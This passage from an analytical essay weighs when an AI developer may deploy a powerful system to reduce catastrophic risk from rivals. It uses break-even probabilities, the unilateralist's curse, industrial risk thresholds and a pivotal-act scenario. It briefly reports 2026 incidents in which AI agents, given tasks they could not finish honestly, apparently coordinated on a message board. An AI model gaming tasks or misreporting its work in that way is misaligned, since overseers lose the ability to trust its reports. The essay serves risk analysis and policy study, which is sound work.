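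A good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor considered two hypothetical forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. They calculated that telling the two apart would take around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score, another standard measure. A forecaster who rated every one-in-a-million danger at 1% could therefore keep an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are inflated, partly because people who already fear AI are more likely to join the groups that produce the forecasts.

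In the debates Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, a high estimate of AI risk was a reason to restrict AI. For a defensive deployment, a high estimate of rivals' risk is a reason to release a powerful system, because it raises the break-even probability. An inflated estimate would therefore make the deployer less cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor say forecasts may be useful to companies, but they object to using them in policy because governments must justify burdensome decisions to the people who bear the burden. However, a company that deploys on everyone's behalf imposes the same kind of burden.

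Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know this. They also recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

Together, these two requirements are a useful test for a deployer. A tool that patches software flaws is worth having even if no rival is dangerous, and more so if one is. A system that restrains other developers by force makes sense only if *r* is large, so the case for it depends heavily on the estimate with the weakest support.

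### When a comparison is sturdier than its parts

The deployer may not need accurate figures if it can tell which risk is larger. Williams and colleagues criticise how AI companies compare themselves with competitors, but they accept that relative risks can be meaningful when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. For example, a method that overstates both risks by 20% will still show which is larger.

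The comparison works if the same error affects both the developer's own risk and its rivals' risk. In the main example, the own-failure probability was 4%, and the deployment cut the rival risk from 20% to 15%, which made the break-even probability 5.9%. Suppose the developer has overestimated the difficulty of alignment, and all three actual risks are a fifth as large. The own-failure probability is then 0.8% and the break-even probability is about 1%, so deploying still helps.

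An error in the figures for rivals' risk alone can change the decision. Suppose rivals have good safeguards that the deployer can't see, and their risk is really 10%, which the deployment would cut to 7.5%. The break-even probability then falls to 2.7%, so a system with a 4% chance of failure should not be deployed.

A simple formula shows how much sharing is necessary. Suppose the estimates of *f* and of the break-even probability are both uncertain, with the same standard deviation σ on a logarithmic scale, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The standard deviation of their ratio, on the same scale, is

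σ√(2(1 − ρ))

The typical error in the ratio is smaller than the typical error in each estimate (σ) only if the correlation between the errors (ρ) is above one half. If each estimate is typically out by a factor of three, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the typical error in the ratio to a factor of 1.6. If the errors are independent, the ratio is typically out by a factor of 4.7.

The 2026 incidents are evidence of some shared error. Both companies traced the incidents partly to tasks that their models couldn't complete honestly. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Because developers train their models in similar ways, one that learns this about its own models also learns something about its rivals' models.

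But much of the error isn't shared. The deployer has seen its own safeguards and can only guess at its rivals', which tends to make its own look better. It also knows about its own near misses, while its rivals may not have disclosed theirs, which has the opposite effect. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safety measures or underrate their competitors', and that commercial pressure can make this worse. This bias pushes the two estimates in opposite directions. If a developer reports half of its true own-failure probability and twice the true break-even probability, its comparison is off by a factor of four.

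And no comparison of safeguards, however accurate, can tell a developer how much its deployment would change its rivals' behaviour.

### Deciding with ranges

Suppose the deployer can say only that the rival risk is between 10% and 40%, and that deploying would cut it by between 5% and 50% of its value. The table gives the break-even probability at the ends of these ranges.

| Rival risk (*r*) | Deployment cuts it by 5% | Deployment cuts it by 50% |
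|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 5.3% |
| 40% | 3.2% | 25% |

If the deployer estimates its own probability of failure at between 2% and 10%, the comparison doesn't show whether deploying would lower or raise the total risk. Deploying could cut it from 40% to 21.6% or raise it from 10% to 18.6%.

The table suggests where more research would help most. With the rival risk fixed at 20%, moving from the smallest cut to the largest raises the break-even probability about ninefold, from 1.2% to 11.1%. With the cut fixed at 20%, moving from the lowest rival risk to the highest raises it about fivefold, from 2.2% to 11.8%. This deployer would therefore learn more by finding out whether its deployment works than by studying how dangerous AI is, the subject of most public argument. A narrow release to a few defenders might provide some evidence.

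If the developer has to decide before then, the obvious rule is to use the best single estimate of each quantity, but the decision can depend on how it averages each range. Ordinary midpoints give a rival risk of 25%, a cut of 27.5% and an own-failure probability of 6%. The break-even probability is then 8.4%, so the developer deploys. When the high end of a range is many times the low end, many analysts would instead use the geometric midpoint, which is the square root of the two ends multiplied together. For the same ranges, that gives a rival risk of 20%, a cut of about 16% and an own-failure probability of 4.5%. The break-even probability is then 3.8%, so the developer holds back.

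Bates argues that means are misleading when conditional probabilities are uncertain over several orders of magnitude. He preferred to show how likely each level of risk was, and found it more likely than not that the risk was below 3%. This describes the uncertainty better than one number can, but a developer trying to minimise the chance of catastrophe should still use the mean to decide. Suppose a developer thinks its own-failure probability is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The middle value is 1%, but the mean is 3.7%, so if 1,000 developers deployed in that position and their beliefs were accurate, about 37 would cause a catastrophe. Nine tenths of that mean comes from the 10% guess, so the result depends mostly on how likely the developer considers its most pessimistic figure.

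A worst-case rule compares the worst outcome of each option instead of averaging. The worst outcome of holding back is a 40% risk. The worst outcome of deploying is a 44.2% risk, which assumes a high rival risk, almost no protection and a 10% chance of own-failure, so the rule forbids deployment. It would also forbid many good deployments, because a developer can rarely exclude the possibility that its system will have no effect on rivals. If that possibility counts, even a 0.1% chance of own-failure makes deploying worse than doing nothing in the worst case.

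Some decision theorists prefer to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the gap between the chosen option and what would have been best. In this example, deploying could add 8.6 percentage points of risk, and holding back could forgo a reduction of 18.4 points. Minimising regret therefore favours deployment, whereas the other cautious-sounding rule favours holding back on the same numbers.

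Requiring a margin makes the decision less sensitive to the method of averaging. Suppose the developer may deploy only if its own-failure probability is below a tenth of the break-even probability. The two sets of midpoints then give bars of 0.8% and 0.4%, and the developer's estimates of 6% and 4.5% exceed both, so it could not deploy under either method. But a margin can also block a deployment that would reduce the total risk. If the rival risk really is 40% and the deployment would halve it, a tenfold margin rules out a system with a 3% chance of failure and leaves the total risk at 40% instead of 22%. A sensible margin would shrink as the estimates improved.

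All these rules assume that somebody can list what might happen, but Carpenter and colleagues doubt that anyone can do so for frontier AI. They consider this situation worse than Knightian uncertainty, in which people know the possible events but not their probabilities. Neither the best estimate nor the worst case can account for a disaster missing from the list. A margin allows for such disasters only crudely, by leaving some room for error of any kind.

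### The most optimistic developer acts first

So far there has been one deployer with one set of estimates. If several developers could make a similar deployment, the one that goes first will tend to be the one with the rosiest view of its own system. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this causes trouble even when everyone means well. In their model, *N* people can each take an action that affects everybody, and each estimates its value as the true value *V* plus a random error. Each acts if the estimate is positive. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one person acts is

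1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

If the action is harmful by one standard deviation of the error in people's estimates, one person alone would wrongly take it 16% of the time. With five people, at least one takes it 58% of the time. This happens even though none of them is biased or selfish, because the person with the highest estimate of the action's value decides, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, since the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

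One historical example from Bostrom and colleagues closely resembles a defensive deployment. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms might make a bomb of unprecedented power, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on such a bomb, and he told his colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit this disclosure with starting Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

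Suppose five AI developers have similar systems, each with a true own-failure probability of 10%, and their estimates scatter independently by a factor of three (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). The lowest of the five estimates is typically about 2.8%. If all five use the 5.9% break-even probability from the main example as their threshold, there is an 85% chance that at least one will think its system safe enough to deploy. Deploying that system would raise the total risk from 20% to 23.5%.

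The same selection effect applies to estimates of rivals' risk, so the developer that acts has probably overestimated both that risk and the protection its deployment would provide, as well as underestimated its own chance of failure. If the break-even estimates also vary independently by a factor of three, the most optimistic of the five developers will typically understate the ratio of its own risk to the break-even probability by a factor of about six. Self-serving bias would add to this error, because the calculation assumes that the average developer gets the ratio right.

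Bostrom and colleagues proposed three kinds of correction. The developers can share their evidence before deciding, each adjust for the likelihood that the one who acts is the most optimistic, or follow a rule that gives the decision to the group even if some members privately disagree. The table compares some versions of these corrections for the five developers and includes a case where the true own-failure probability is 3%, so a deployment would help.

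| How the developers decide | Chance of deploying if *f* is really 10% | Chance of deploying if *f* is really 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 85% | Over 99% |
| Each acts only below an estimate of 2% | 31% | 89% |
| One developer, chosen in advance, decides | 31% | 73% |
| Majority vote | 18% | 87% |
| All use the average of their estimates (on a log scale) | 14% | 91% |

Sharing estimates does best and blocks few useful deployments. But the table assumes that the developers' errors are independent. If all five rely on the same kind of safety test and it misses a flaw, the average of their estimates is no better than a single estimate. They would also have to show one another evidence that may be commercially valuable or dangerous to spread.

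A developer can adjust its own estimate without talking to the others, but it needs a rough idea of how many could act. The count should include those who could have acted and chose not to. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, observes that the other participants in an auction may include everyone in the world with any interest in the item. The adjustment works properly only if the other developers make it too. It doesn't matter who acts in the model of Bostrom and colleagues, but it matters a great deal here. If the careful developers all tighten their bars and a reckless one doesn't, the reckless one is more likely to go first.

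The curse also applies to restraint. Bostrom and colleagues note that the same model, with the signs reversed, covers cases where any one member of a group can spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation. If five developers agree to pause and any of them can end the pause by leaving, the one that most overestimates the danger from its rivals is the most likely to leave, and it might well describe its exit as a defensive deployment.

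One objection to this deference is that the historical record doesn't clearly favour it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede this themselves. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. The second explanation hardly applies to today's AI companies, which have strong commercial reasons to act first. The record also can't include any unilateral act that ended civilisation, so it is a poor guide to the risk in question.

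Bostrom and colleagues point out that polling only those able to act can skew a vote, because anyone who thought the project a bad idea may never have developed the ability. A vote among the leading AI developers would leave out every researcher who declined to build such systems for fear of what they might do, as well as nearly everyone who would be harmed if the voters chose wrongly.

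## Setting an acceptable chance of failure

A developer that knew its own probability of failure exactly would still have to decide how high a probability to accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews how regulators in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and shipping chose their risk limits, and identifies three main methods. Some regulators looked at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving. Most copied a limit from another industry or country. A few, notably in shipping, systematically weighed harms against benefits.

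A defensive deployer that sets its limit by weighing harms against benefits gets the break-even probability again, because the benefit it offers is a lower risk from rivals. Limits copied from other industries, or based on the risks people already accept, don't depend on rivals.

### Tolerability limits

In 1992, the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divided the risks from nuclear power stations into three regions. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the scheme to other hazards. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major industrial hazards, explains that a risk in the middle region is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable.

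According to the safety consultancy Risktec, regulators usually tolerate a yearly risk of death of at most 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. A risk of 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) chose the workers' limit because it was close to the risk that people in the most dangerous jobs already faced, so this absolute limit was itself based on a comparison. HSE also didn't expect one set of limits to suit every hazard, and it notes in its nuclear document, hosted by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), that some hazards are arguably more acceptable than others.

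If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying in it is the own-failure probability, *f*. A deployer can therefore compare *f* with a limit on individual risk. In the main example, *f* is 4%, which is 400 times a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year if the deployment lasts one year, and about 80 times the limit if the same risk is spread evenly over five years.

But limits on individual risk are set on the assumption that few people are exposed. If 10,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed each year, one death a year is expected. The same limit applied to eight billion people allows 800,000 expected deaths a year, in this case from a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a single event kills everyone.

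Many regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once, and these limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, the UK treats a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. Switzerland's corresponding limits for fixed installations and tunnels are 100,000 times lower, at 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion.

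Even the looser of these limits, the UK's upper bound, isn't useful when scaled up to eight billion deaths. That is eight million times as many deaths as 1,000, so reducing the limit in proportion would put it at about 1 in 80 billion a year. No developer could show that its system met this limit, because the chance of a flaw in its safety argument would be far larger. In practice the limit would ban powerful systems, and the case for a ban doesn't need this calculation.

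The duty to reduce risk carries over to AI better than the numbers do. Under UK law, an operator can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The same test works well for an AI developer's precautions that cost only money, such as more monitoring staff or a second team of testers. Delay, however, also reduces safety, because it leaves the world exposed to rivals for longer. A legal preference for lives over money gives no reason to accept a larger risk from rivals in exchange for a smaller reduction in one's own. For delay, the sensible duty is the timing condition derived earlier, which is to keep working while another month lowers *f* by more than it raises the risk from rivals.

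### Compton's three in a million

In one well-known story, a scientist racing a dangerous rival set an absolute limit on the acceptable chance of destroying the world. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might set off a runaway nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who directed the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago.

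Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces the number to a 1959 magazine feature by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. She also quoted him as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

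Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, rejected this account. He wrote in 1976 that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". In an interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said that Compton had never seen the calculations and so kept worrying. Bethe also thought that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Horgan's article gives a different number, one in three million, which is a ninth of Buck's figure.

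Bethe had once been less categorical. Time reported that he told a Senate committee that any possibility of igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". A 1946 report by three of the project's scientists found that a chain reaction was not likely at any temperature, but also that a further effect made it impossible. The physics is well settled, but it is doubtful that anyone at the time compared a calculated probability with a limit.

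Even if Compton did set the limit, how strict it was depended on what he thought would happen without the bomb. Suppose he believed that building it cut the chance of a Nazi victory by 10 percentage points. Accepting at most a three-in-a-million chance of ending the world would mean treating that outcome as about 33,000 times as bad as a Nazi victory. In a defensive deployment, a catastrophe caused by a rival may be just as bad as one caused by the deployer, in which case this reason for a tiny limit disappears. The physicists could also settle their question by calculation before the test, but no calculation can establish what an AI system's goals are.

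### Limits proposed for AI

Koessler and colleagues described how AI companies and regulators could choose a limit on risk, but did not propose a specific one. They recommended that companies define how much risk is too much, then use that definition to decide which model capabilities require stronger safeguards. Until risk estimates become more reliable, the limit should inform decisions but not determine them. They saw a benefit in setting the limit in advance, because a company that has already built a system has a strong reason to judge its risk acceptable. But a fixed limit also gives the company an incentive to produce a risk estimate just below it.

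A risk limit means little unless it states what it covers. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is close to the 90 in a million that the separate limits added up to. Similarly, an AI developer that is allowed a 1% risk for each deployment can take a 9.6% risk over ten deployments.

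*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget, which limits how much risk each component of an AI system may contribute. It defines risk as the expected harm from the system's behaviour over a stated period, and notes that this risk changes with the data, computing power and conditions of use. A budget that covers a period of time would deal with the ten-deployments problem, but someone still has to choose its size.

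In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive minimum standards that every company would share. For cyberattacks, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm a successful attack does, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. They start from an estimate of about $500 billion a year in worldwide damage (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). The result also depends on how the developer releases the model, because releasing open weights allows more misuse than giving access only to selected customers.

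This method works best where there are many attacks to count. Anterola and colleagues call their own cyber figures illustrative, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to support any number. Their remaining category is AI that automates AI research, which could make a loss of control more likely. For this category, they proposed checking whether a model breaks the existing trend in AI progress instead of estimating expected harm. The method is even less suited to a worldwide catastrophe caused by a misaligned system, because such a catastrophe has never happened and could happen only once.

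Few companies have come closer to setting a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave six of twelve companies a score of 10% or less for showing that their thresholds and safeguards keep the remaining risk within tolerance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", used for help with biological weapons, describe a real concern but are too vague to enforce consistently. Clymer and colleagues used the 0.1% threshold in their work on safety cases as an example and did not argue that society should accept it.

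### Reactors, trains and self-driving cars

Other standards compare a new technology with something that already exists. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death that the average person living near a reactor faces from other accidents. Americans had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal amounts to about 5 in 10 million a year. The main example's 4% is 80,000 times as high.

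The Commission's baseline consists mostly of car crashes, falls and fires, so a badly run reactor in another state hardly changes it. If an AI developer instead used the 20% risk from rivals as its baseline, its allowance would be 0.1% of that, or 1 in 5,000, and would double if rivals became twice as dangerous. Similarly, Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. The reactor goal also limits only the risk that the reactor adds, so a deployer that met it would have shown that its system was nearly harmless, but not that it protected anyone.

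The French railway rule GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good") requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. This makes sense for trains because a passenger on the new train isn't also riding the old one. A defensive deployer's system usually runs alongside its rivals' systems, so being as safe as theirs is not enough. The rule applies here only if "globally" refers to the total risk, in which case its limit is the break-even probability.

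The rail baseline also tends to improve, since each new train has to match the best so far, whereas an AI baseline that includes rivals' latest models can get worse. Williams and colleagues found it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each new release of open weights against the previous one. If twenty successive models each carry an independent 0.5% chance of catastrophe, each looks like a small addition, but together they carry a 9.5% chance.

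*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether their baseline includes existing AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, says that comparing with the current situation allows "risk creep", while comparing with a fixed year, such as 2023, could handicap a developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards. For a defensive deployment, the right baseline is what would happen if the deployer did not deploy, which is different from both the risk in 2023 and the risk from a rival's latest model.

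In 2017, a German government ethics commission proposed that regulators license self-driving cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, a standard it called a "positive balance of risks". The same year, Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in almost all of the scenarios they modelled.

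The main example passes this test, since deploying cuts the total risk from 20% to 18.4%, a relative improvement of 8%. But a developer that wrongly believes its AI lowers the total risk may not find out until the catastrophe happens. By contrast, if regulators approve a car they believe is 10% safer and it turns out to be 10% more dangerous, they will eventually see the mistake in crash statistics and can take the car off the road. Kalra and Groves' result supports deploying a modest improvement that one can measure and reverse, so it gives less support to an 8% improvement that the developer has only estimated.

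### Yudkowsky's fifty percent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for extreme pessimism about AI, accepted a far higher chance of failure than any regulator does. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that he would take a powerful system that could carry out some pivotal task if its chance of killing more than a billion people was below fifty percent.

He assumed that the alternative was almost certain death for everyone. He thought nobody could simply decide not to build such systems, because computing hardware was everywhere and knowledge of algorithms kept spreading. Within two years of the leading developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. If all the large developers held back together, they would only delay the outcome, unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely. The pivotal task therefore had to prevent anyone else from building a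 system that would destroy the world. His usual example was burning all the specialised chips that AI runs on, though he said he didn't advocate this.

On those assumptions, *r* is close to 100% and a successful deployment brings *s* close to zero, so the break-even probability is close to 100%. A deployment with a 50% chance of failure would roughly halve the risk. The failure he was prepared to accept might also be less severe than the alternative. He wrote, "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," and a disaster that kills over a billion people could leave billions alive.

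In the main example, the same system would raise the total risk from 20% to 57.5%. Even if it removed all the danger from rivals, a system with a 50% chance of failure would reduce the total risk only if the rival risk was above 50%. Yudkowsky's number depends on his view that agreements only buy time, so anyone who thinks an agreement could bring the rival risk down to 6% can't use that number.

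He used the 50% figure to argue that current methods were nowhere near achieving even that, not to recommend it as a standard. He expected that anyone who could make a powerful system less than certain to kill everybody could probably get the chance below 5% with slightly more effort.

This argument also counts against narrow uses. Yudkowsky denied that any AI task was both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop other developers. If he is right, the patching tool that appeared to cut the risk from rivals from 20% to 17% would only delay the catastrophe, and its benefit over a long enough period would be close to zero.

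### The main example against each bar

The table compares the 4% own-failure probability with each limit, treating it as the risk from one year's deployment.

| Bar | Limit on own-failure probability | Result for 4% |
|---|---|---|
| UK upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 400 times too high |
| UK "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million a year | 40,000 times too high |
| Limit attributed to Compton | 3 in a million | About 13,000 times too high |
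| US reactor goal | About 5 in 10 million a year | 80,000 times too high |
| Clymer and colleagues' example | 0.1% | 40 times too high |
| Rail rule or positive balance of risks, applied to total risk | 5.9% | Passes |
| Yudkowsky's remark | 50%, if the alternative is near-certain extinction | His assumption doesn't hold |

Small adjustments won't make these standards agree. Two people can both describe the example correctly and still judge it differently. An engineer trained in nuclear safety would regard a 4% chance of worldwide catastrophe as absurd, while someone who looks only at total risk would regard refusing the deployment as accepting an extra 1.6 percentage points of risk.

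### A combined rule

A developer could use both kinds of bar. It would deploy only if its own-failure probability was below a fixed ceiling, *c*, and also below the break-even probability divided by a margin for error, *m*:

*f* < *c* and *f* < (*r* − *s*)/(*m*(1 − *s*))

The developer would also have a duty to keep making the system safer as long as the work lowered the total risk, and to choose a narrower use if that would lower it further.

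Structural engineers have long used such margins. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) mentions factors of four or more for fasteners on critical structures, and adds that a lower factor can be enough if the engineer has already assumed the worst conditions. But engineers can measure how much load a bolt will bear, while a developer has to estimate the ratio between *f* and the break-even probability. In the earlier example with independent errors, that estimate was typically out by a factor of 4.7. A system that just meets a fourfold margin would then have about a 19% chance of being over the break-even point. With a tenfold margin the chance is about 7%, assuming that the estimates aren't biased. A tenfold margin also covers the typical error of the most optimistic of five developers, which was a factor of about six.

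The ceiling is harder to justify. A limit of 1 in a million would be in line with the standards of other industries, but no developer could show that a powerful system met it. Developers might be able to produce relevant evidence for a 1% ceiling, but that is 100 times the UK's upper limit for the public and would allow 80 million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone. The next table uses 1% only to illustrate the rule, since nobody has shown that 1% is acceptable. All the cases are invented, and several come from earlier examples.

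| Deployment | *f* | Rival risk, before and after | Below 1% ceiling? | Below a tenth of break-even? | Total risk, without and with deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 4% | 20% → 15% | No | No | 20% → 18.4% |
| Patching tool | 0.2% | 20% → 17% | Yes | Yes | 20% → 17.2% |
| Fairly safe system, careful rivals | 0.5% | 1% → 0.8% | Yes | No | 1% → 1.3% |
| Fairly safe system, dangerous rivals | 2% | 40% → 5% | No | Yes | 40% → 6.9% |
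| Risky system, very dangerous rivals | 9% | 95% → 10% | No | Yes | 95% → 18.1% |

Only the patching tool passes. A ceiling isn't enough by itself, because in the careful-rivals case a system with only a 0.5% chance of failure would still raise the total risk. But in the last two cases, the ceiling rules out deployments that would greatly reduce the risk if the estimates were right.

The main example fails both tests, but this may only mean that the developer should wait. Suppose the rival risk is spread evenly over five years and safety work cuts *f* by 10% a month. The best time to deploy under the timing condition is after 14 months, when *f* has fallen to about 1%, which gives a total risk of 17% over the five years. Also waiting for the tenfold margin takes about two years and gives a total of 17.3%. Both are better than the 18.4% from deploying immediately, so the margin does little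 harm here. If safety work had stalled with *f* at 4%, the tenfold margin would permanently prevent deployment and raise the total risk by 1.6 percentage points.

### What the ceiling costs

The ceiling raises the total risk much more when rivals are dangerous. In the case with a 2% chance of failure, the developer would need about seven months to get below 1% at the same rate of progress. Over five years, the delay would raise the total risk from 6.9% to 10.9%. If the developer couldn't improve the system any further, the ceiling would leave the total at 40%, and someone who cares about preventing catastrophe would want a very good reason for accepting that.

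Doubts about the estimates don't fully answer this objection. Suppose the developer is badly wrong about its rivals, and deploying would cut their risk only from 10% to 9%. Deploying would then raise the total risk from 10% to 10.8%, an increase of 0.8 percentage points. If the original figures were right, it would lower the total by 33 points. Deploying would therefore be the better bet even if the developer thought the original figures had only a 3% chance of being right.

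But that argument relies on *f* really being 2%. The case for a ceiling is that it uses only the number the developer has the most evidence for. A comparison also depends on how dangerous rivals are and how they will react, and a developer that wants to deploy can be wrong about both without outsiders being able to show it. A ceiling doesn't protect against a developer that underestimates its own risk, so outsiders would need to check that estimate too.

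### What a comparison permits

Without a ceiling, a developer could justify any chance of failure, however high, if its rivals were dangerous enough. The risky system in the table has a 9% chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe, and it passes the comparison even with a tenfold margin. If five developers each used the same argument to accept a 9% risk, and their systems failed independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 38%.

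The blog post *marginal risk is bs* imagines a virus laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Most people would want that laboratory closed, however many others were leaking. A commenter objected that AI developers think they are improving the odds, and don't defend themselves by saying that they add only a little risk. The author replied that he was criticizing how "marginal risk" had become an accepted excuse for unacceptable risks, whatever any one developer's motives were.

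The commenter has a point, since a defensive deployer does claim to lower the total risk. But an example in the author's reply shows how misleading a comparison with other developers can be. It has three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. Two of them create a 96% risk, and the third raises it to 99.2%. The third developer's system would probably destroy everything, yet it adds only 3.2 percentage points, so it would need to offer very little protection to reduce the total risk.

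Koessler and colleagues warned that if limits account for the systems competitors are expected to release, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A fixed ceiling interrupts this cycle because it doesn't rise when a rival is reckless.

The ceiling could also mark the point above which the developer no longer makes the decision. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk limit might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, which could then have the power to veto the decision or be required to approve it. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set such limits. (Whether even a government could consent to this risk on everyone's behalf is a separate question.) A developer with a 2% chance of failure, and evidence that the risk from rivals is 40%, would then have to justify the launch to somebody without a stake in it.

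A regulator could be too slow, or could want its own country's developer to win. It would also need access to the evidence long before the emergency. But it has options that the developer lacks. A government convinced by the evidence of a 40% risk has strong grounds for stopping the dangerous rival directly where it has the power, and the deployment might then be unnecessary.

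## Whether a lower total risk makes the deployment permissible

Suppose the deployer's figures are right and deploying would lower the total risk. In the main example, its own system has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, and deploying cuts the risk from other developers from 20% to 15%. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, holding back means 1.6 billion expected deaths (the number of people at risk times the probability), and deploying means about 1.47 billion. Deploying would save 128 million lives on average.

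The deployment would impose 320 million expected deaths of its own and avert 448 million from rivals. The second figure slightly overstates the benefit, because it includes 48 million expected deaths from the 0.6% of cases (4% of 15%) in which the deployer's system kills everyone before a rival's system would have done so. The deployment would prevent the other 400 million.

A developer that moves from these figures to the conclusion that it may deploy relies on four premises:

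1. Only outcomes matter, which here means the expected number of deaths.
2. Rivals will build and run dangerous systems even if the deployer holds back.
3. The deployer knows this, and knows the probabilities well enough to compare them.
4. No other option would leave the total risk lower.

The last premise is false in the main example if the developer could release the patching tool instead, because total risk would then be 17.2% rather than 18.4%. Rivals' conduct may not be fixed either, since agreements and public restraint can change it. But many people would object to the deployment even if the developer were right about all the facts, because they reject the claim that only outcomes matter.

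### The case for deploying

Consequentialists judge acts entirely by their results. In *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism, the best-known version of this view, and Bernard Williams attacks it. Smart thought that anyone who follows a moral rule when breaking it would prevent suffering has to answer a charge of heartlessness. He saw no reason to follow a rule that exists for people's benefit when following it leaves them worse off. A developer that refused to deploy because of the rule that companies must never endanger the public would face this charge, since its refusal would leave the public in more danger.

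Refusing can also look self-regarding. In his Nobel speech, Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn said that a brave man may have to let lies come into the world, and even rule it, but not with his help. Jonathan Glover discusses this line in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of his 1975 essay "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". He objects that when a refusal makes the outcome worse, the person who refuses keeps his hands clean while other people bear the harm. He recalls a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel pulls a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire by an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away because the onion is hers, and it breaks.

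Glover also thought that people confuse judging a person with judging an act. Someone who can't bring himself to kill has an admirable trait, but it may still lead him to the wrong decision. So one can admire an engineer who resigns rather than launch a risky system and still think the company should launch it.

The deployment also has the advantage of not sacrificing some people to save others, as the choices in many hard ethical cases do. On the deployer's figures, it lowers everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe from 20% to 18.4%, so anyone who wanted only to survive would want it to go ahead.

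### Causing deaths and allowing them

Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die. If they are right, each of the 320 million deaths the deployer would cause should count for more than each of the 448 million it would otherwise allow. Suppose each death it causes counts as much as *k* deaths it allows. Deploying is then justified only if the own-failure probability is below (*r* − *s*)/(*k* − *s*). This is the same limit as in the earlier case where the deployer's catastrophe was *k* times as bad as a rival's.

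The main example passes only if *k* is below 1.4 (448 divided by 320). If *k* is 10, the limit on own-failure probability is about 0.5%. The patching tool imposes 16 million expected deaths and averts about 243 million, so it passes for any *k* up to about 15.

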